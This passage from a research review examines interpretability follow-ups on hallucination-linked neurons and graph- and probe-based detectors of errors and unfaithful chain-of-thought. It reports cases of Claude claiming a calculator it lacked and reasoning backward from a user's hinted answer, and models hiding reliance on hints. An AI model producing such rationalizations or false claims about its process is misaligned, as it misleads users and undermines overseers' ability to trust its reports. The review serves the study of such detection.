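| Cavus and colleagues, MedGemma 4B | Accuracy on biomedical questions | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Correct titles | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
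| Chen and colleagues | Correct authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Correct venues | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |

Nguyen's results are the best evidence that H-Neurons do something specific. Tripling their activations raised agreement with misleading texts to 70.5%, while doing the same to eight sets of random neurons left it at about 66%. H-Neurons also had a consistent effect on whether the model accepted false premises, and random neurons did not. General damage to the model is therefore unlikely to explain the results on these two benchmarks. But the replication covers only one model, and Nguyen had not yet checked whether the intervention harmed the model's other abilities.

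The original finding that H-Neurons make models comply with more harmful requests held up less well, and may be partly an effect of cutting responses short. Nguyen first limited responses to 256 tokens, as the original study did, and the share of harmful answers rose by 6.2 percentage points between switching the neurons off and tripling their activations. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the rise was only 3 points and no longer statistically significant. The model often began with a long disclaimer and gave the harmful content afterwards. Amplifying the neurons shortened the disclaimer, so more of the harmful content fit into the first 256 tokens. *Detection Is Not Enough*, a summary of the same project, adds that the result depends on how one grades the answers. Yes-or-no grading showed no clear increase in harmful answers, while more detailed grading showed that the answers became more substantial.

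There is little evidence that the hallucination neurons control factual accuracy. If they caused wrong answers, switching them off should have made the model more accurate, but accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. Cavus and colleagues say that their intervention confirms the original causal claim because the drop to 47.2% is statistically significant. However, switching off random neurons caused a drop more than half as large, and the reported significance test compares the selected neurons with no intervention rather than with random ones.

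One possible reason is that Cavus's team counted every neuron with a nonzero weight as an H-Neuron, which can include neurons with negative weights. Those neurons are more active when the answer is right, so switching off both kinds together is not a clean test of the original claim.

Vaddi and Vaddi found that switching the neurons off in three models changed the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activity changed it by even less. The medical study tried three ways of choosing what to change, across 16 combinations of model and dataset, and none had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Its weakest tests included fewer than 50 wrong answers, but the larger ones found no effect either. The study changed only one layer at a time, so it can't rule out that a broader intervention would work.

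### Did the citations really improve?

The citation study is the exception, because switching off the selected neurons made some parts of the references more accurate. However, each figure comes from only about 100 references, so the improvement in titles amounts to six or seven references. Accuracy fell slightly for publication years and clearly for venues.

The comparison with random neurons shows a large difference for titles, mostly because the random neurons did so much damage. Switching off a few of the model's 1.77 million neurons at random lowered title accuracy by 16 points, which is surprising because random neurons had almost no effect in Nguyen's tests or in Vaddi and Vaddi's.

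The neurons' effects also weren't very specific to the parts of a reference they were supposed to control. Switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%, but switching off the year neurons raised it almost as much, to 23.2%, and slightly lowered year accuracy. Amplifying the DOI neurons fourfold, which should have caused more errors, also raised author accuracy to 23.7%. The six-point gain from switching off the author neurons could therefore easily be noise.

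Chen and colleagues relied more on their amplification results. When they amplified the neurons for any one of the five parts of a reference fourfold, the model's accuracy on that part fell. Title accuracy, for example, fell from 76.3% to 4.7%. But amplifying the title neurons also reduced correct authors to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage to the model than hallucination specific to titles. They did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so it is unclear how much accuracy would fall if any neurons were amplified this strongly.

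The model wrote new references in every condition, so even a real improvement may mean that it listed better-known papers, rather than that it recalled the same papers more accurately. Giving the model a fixed list of titles and asking only for the authors could distinguish these explanations.

### What the accuracy scores cannot show

The studies that found an effect on compliance and those that found none on accuracy may both be right. If H-Neurons make a model rely more on the text it is given, as the previous section suggested, they can easily change its answer when that text is misleading. An ordinary trivia question contains no competing claim, so the same neurons may have little effect on the answer. Changing a model's neurons also can't supply a fact the model never learned.

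In that case, the best outcome is that the model declines to answer, but most of these studies could not detect such an improvement. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 50 wrongly, and switching off some neurons turns 20 of the wrong answers into "I don't know". Hallucinations have fallen by 40%, but accuracy is still 50%. Cavus's scoring would miss this improvement because it counts a refusal as a wrong answer. In the other two studies, most tasks require the model to choose from a few options, which leaves little room for declining.

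The null results neither refute nor support the idea that hallucination is a form of over-compliance. If it is, suppressing H-Neurons should turn invented answers into refusals while leaving correct answers unchanged. None of the five follow-ups tested this directly. A direct test would need open-ended questions, including some too hard for the model, and separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals.

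Correct and wrong answers need to be counted separately, because an intervention can have a much larger effect than a random one and still make the answers worse. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, switching off 200 sparse autoencoder features had far more effect than switching off random ones, but for entities the model knew, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct answers fell from 8% to zero.

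## Can a graph reveal that an answer or explanation is unreliable?

Sometimes it can. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out a calculation that ended at the answer its user had suggested, and the attribution graph indicated that the model had worked backwards from that answer. Several groups have since tried to replace the person reading the graph with a classifier that uses the graph's shape to predict whether the answer is correct. These classifiers usually beat simple measures of the model's confidence, but they transfer poorly to new tasks and may partly detect things other than errors.

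### A calculation, a guess and a rationalization

Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples.

In the first case, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph shows it calculating the square root of 64, so the written reasoning appears faithful.

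The other two examples required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't calculate directly. In one of them, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, so Claude was apparently guessing. Not finding a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one would be, because the graph is incomplete. Claude might, for instance, have favored certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

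In the last example, the problem multiplied the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, Claude got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. The true cosine is about 0.76, so the invented value doesn't look suspicious.

Interventions supported this interpretation. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer that the user suggested, Claude's reasoning in the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, it still found the correct answer, though with some second-guessing.

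The last test needs no graph, since anyone can change a hint and see whether the answer follows it. The graph also shows the intermediate step, division by 5, but it doesn't explain why Claude used the hint at all, which probably depends on attention. Lindsey's team also calls the example somewhat artificial and notes that they already had a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor usually has no such guess, so the team suggests looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that hold across prompts and could serve as an automatic classifier.

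### Turning graphs into statistics

Researchers at Meta built a classifier of this kind for a related problem, finding wrong steps in a chain of thought. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* describes their method, CRV. It draws a graph at the last token of each reasoning step and reduces it to a list of statistics, including the number of active features, their activations and influence, how densely the nodes are connected, and the shortest path from the prompt to the output. A classifier made of many small decision trees then predicts from these statistics whether the step is wrong.

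The researchers tested CRV on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Boolean expressions such as "not (True and False)", arithmetic expressions, and school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to single lines of code written by Gemma 2 2B. The table gives AUROC scores for both studies. The last column shows the range of scores for classifiers trained on only one of the study's other tasks.

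| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Graph classifier trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.46–0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Word problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.44–0.57 |
| Python | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Java | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59–0.62 |
| C++ | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.57–0.59 |

On the task they were trained for, the graph classifiers clearly beat the alternatives, which mostly measure how confident the model is in its next token or how its internal vectors change from layer to layer. The arithmetic classifier had the strongest result, but even it would be hard to use to detect errors, because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it has to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms.

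The classifiers work much less well on tasks they weren't trained on. One trained on arithmetic steps does worse on word problems than a simple confidence score that needs no training, even though word problems contain arithmetic. The Meta researchers conclude that different tasks produce different signs of error. A classifier trained on all three tasks scored close to the specialized classifiers on arithmetic and word problems, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if its training includes examples of each.

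He and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. They write that code errors show up as universal patterns in the graph, because the transferred classifiers still beat one measure of confidence. But the margins are small, and for C++ the best transferred classifier only matches the best untrained method. Their labels also come from GPT-4o's classification of each line, not from running the code, so the classifiers may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as an error.

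Signs of error may also differ between models. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) studies graphs of attention weights, which are simpler than attribution graphs. It links hallucination in three model families to bottlenecks in the flow of information, but the exact pattern depends on the family.

### Shallow graphs behind wrong answers

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. Models still make mistakes even when the documents contain the answer. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to study these mistakes in Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. They compared 500 correct answers with 500 wrong ones for each of three datasets, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They merged the features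 at each token, so their graphs show how information moves between tokens.

The graphs of correct answers were deeper, meaning that their longest path had more steps. They also had more connections per node and fewer groups of unconnected nodes, and influence was less concentrated in a single node. In Llama, correct answers relied more on the middle layers and wrong answers more on the early ones. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the difference between integrating the evidence and matching it superficially to the question.

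A simpler explanation is that the wrong answers contained less reasoning. In one of the paper's two examples of mistakes, the question asks which character an actor plays in a film, and the model stops after naming the actor. In the other, the model responds that the documents don't mention the answer. Both responses stop before the last step of the reasoning, so a shallower graph would be unsurprising. Most people also wouldn't call the second response a hallucination, because it is an admission of ignorance.

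The size of a graph affects some of these statistics directly. If a graph has $n$ nodes and $E$ edges, its density is the share of possible edges that exist, and its average degree is the number of edges per node, counting both incoming and outgoing ones:

$$\text{density} = \frac{E}{n(n-1)}, \qquad \text{average degree} = \frac{2E}{n} = 2(n-1)\times\text{density}$$

At a density of 0.1, a 50-node graph has an average degree of 9.8 and a 100-node graph has one of 19.8, so the larger graph seems better connected only because it has more nodes. Guo's team found that graphs of correct answers had a higher density as well, so size can't explain everything, but they didn't compare answers of equal length.

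They also trained a neural network to classify the graphs. Averaged over the three datasets, it was 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. Asking the model is a weak baseline, since the network learned from labeled examples and the model did not. The study reports no comparison with a trained probe and no test of transfer between datasets.

The most useful result came from testing a pattern in the graphs, which suggested that wrong answers come from too little attention to the question in the early layers. When the researchers strengthened attention within the question, weakened early attention to the documents, and strengthened the question's later influence on the answer, Llama's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers out of 667. However, they had used the same 667 questions to find the pattern, and they didn't check whether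 other changes to attention would have helped as much.

### Comparing written reasoning with internal steps

A correct answer can come with an unfaithful explanation, so an error detector isn't enough to find cases like the cosine problem. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (May 2026) tries to detect unfaithful reasoning by measuring how much the written reasoning differs from the model's computation.

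The method, CIE-Scorer, builds an internal and an external graph of each chain of thought, with sentences as nodes and edges between consecutive or similar sentences. In the internal graph, a neural network computes each sentence's vector from the attribution graph for a few selected tokens in that sentence. In the external graph, each sentence's vector is the average of the model's layer 15 activations over the sentence. The final score is the distance between the two graphs, which depends on how well both the sentences and their connections match.

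CIE-Scorer was right 69% to 78% of the time, depending on the dataset, when tested on reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. A language model that read the reasoning and followed detailed scoring rules was right 53% to 74% of the time. On the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, CIE-Scorer led by only 1 to 4 points on three of the four datasets.

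It is doubtful whether the distance measures a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it did. Both versions come from the model's activations, and training adjusts them so that the distance is small for examples labeled faithful and large for the rest. People assigned the labels by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as reasoning that justifies an answer chosen in advance, and couldn't observe the model's computation. A simple probe on the layer 15 activations might learn to predict the same labels, but the study doesn't include one.

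CIE-Scorer transferred well between some domains. When trained on biology questions, it did slightly better on logic questions than when trained on logic. Transfer to or from algebra was much worse, with most F1 scores less than half of those from training on the target domain.

### What else could the classifiers be detecting?

Graph statistics depend on other things besides whether the model made an error, such as the length of the text. CRV's transcoders allow at most 128 active features per token in each of 32 layers, or 4,096 per token. The number of active features in the whole graph therefore mostly reflects the length of the text. Yet this number is one of the five statistics that the researchers present as "fingerprints" of error. CRV may still use better evidence than length, but none of its baselines uses length alone.

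He and colleagues found that the AUROC of their Python classifier rose from about 0.80 to almost 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. They conclude that the method becomes more reliable on complex tasks. Another possible explanation is that errors in longer programs are easier to predict from their position or the amount of preceding text.

A control that uses only the text would help. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes one in its study of models that process both images and text. In all three models, its graphs of correlations between neurons predicted hallucination better than averaged word vectors did. The paper treats this as evidence that the graphs contain relevant information and doesn't claim to have built a competitive detector.

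Difficulty can't fully explain CRV's results, because CRV kept its advantage over the other methods when the researchers compared arithmetic problems with the same number of operations. But some steps within a problem are harder than others, and a classifier could learn to recognize the harder ones.

Poor transcoder fit is another possibility. Both CRV and CodeCircuit measure the influence of error nodes. He and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but it may only mean that the text is unlike the transcoder's training data. If unusual text also leads to more mistakes, this statistic will predict errors without showing what causes them.

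CRV's statistics also include the probability of the most likely next token, which directly measures the model's confidence. Removing the group of statistics that contains this probability and the feature counts lowered the arithmetic AUROC from 0.92 to 0.90. Removing the statistics about the graph's shape lowered it only to 0.91, while removing the activations and influence of individual nodes lowered it the most, to 0.88. For arithmetic, then, how the nodes are connected adds little to the other statistics.

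Even a clear difference between the average graphs for right and wrong answers may be of little use for judging a single answer. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports average differences in graph structure between 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers from Gemma 3 4B. In CodeCircuit, the average number of active features differs between correct and incorrect lines by about half a standard deviation. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the AUROC for that statistic is

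$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.64$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of this size is easy to establish with enough examples, but it leaves a large overlap between the two groups.

CRV draws each graph at the last token of a step. The graph explains what the model writes after that step, when any error is already in the text, so the classifier may be detecting how the model reacts to a mistake. When the researchers drew the graph just before the step instead, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.86 for arithmetic and from 0.76 to 0.69 for Boolean expressions, and hardly changed for word problems. Much of the signal is therefore present before the error, although it could reflect the difficulty of the coming step.

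The Meta researchers also used the graphs to correct individual mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 but then multiplied the sum by 7 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers found a strongly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they switched it off, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. This shows that the feature contributed to the mistake. But a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the next word, so the intervention may only have stopped the model from writing "Multiply". One such correction also doesn't show that the classifier's statistics reflect the cause of errors in general.

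### Would a simple probe do as well?

A linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B multiplies 4,096 numbers that the model has already calculated by 4,096 learned weights and adds up the results. A CRV graph can contain up to 4,096 feature nodes. The researchers processed these nodes in batches of 16, so a single reasoning step can require 256 rounds of backward passes through the model, in addition to the computation needed to train the transcoders. They say CRV requires orders of magnitude more computation than other methods and present it as a scientific instrument, not a practical detector.

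CIE-Scorer traces fewer tokens to reduce computation and memory use. It used about half as much memory as CRV, which ran out of memory on two of the four datasets even with an 80-gigabyte chip. But it still has to trace a graph for every sentence, and it selects tokens partly by replacing them and regenerating the rest of the sentence.

The extra effort might be worthwhile if probes failed. They did in the CRV study, with AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.56. However, these probes may have been unusually weak. They used activations averaged over a whole step, and for two of the three tasks, the best layer was the one that represents individual words before the model has processed them in context. Errors were also rare, with only about 250 incorrect Boolean steps, which is very few for a probe with thousands of weights.

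Probes worked better on a problem much like the cosine example. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they counted its reasoning as motivated by the hint. They kept only cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint, then trained nonlinear probes on the models' activations.

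Before the models wrote any reasoning, the probes predicted with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 whether the hint would change the answer. After the reasoning, they were better than GPT-5-nano, which read the full text, at telling motivated answers from ones the model would have given anyway. In one test with Qwen3 8B, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell to nearly chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end, as if the model used the hint again just before answering.

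These labels are better than human judgments of the text because they come from what the model does when the hint is absent. But a probe could still predict them well by detecting that a hint is wrong, without detecting that the model relied on it. If a model usually answers correctly without help, most hints that change its answer are wrong, and most hints that agree with its answer are right. Like the graph classifiers, the probes would have to work on more varied tasks before anyone could trust them.

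A probe also can't show that Claude divided 4 by 5. One could use probes to screen many answers and draw graphs only for the suspicious ones, which would avoid most of the work of making graphs. None of these studies tested that combination. When an auditor already suspects a particular hint, the easiest check is to remove it and ask the question again.
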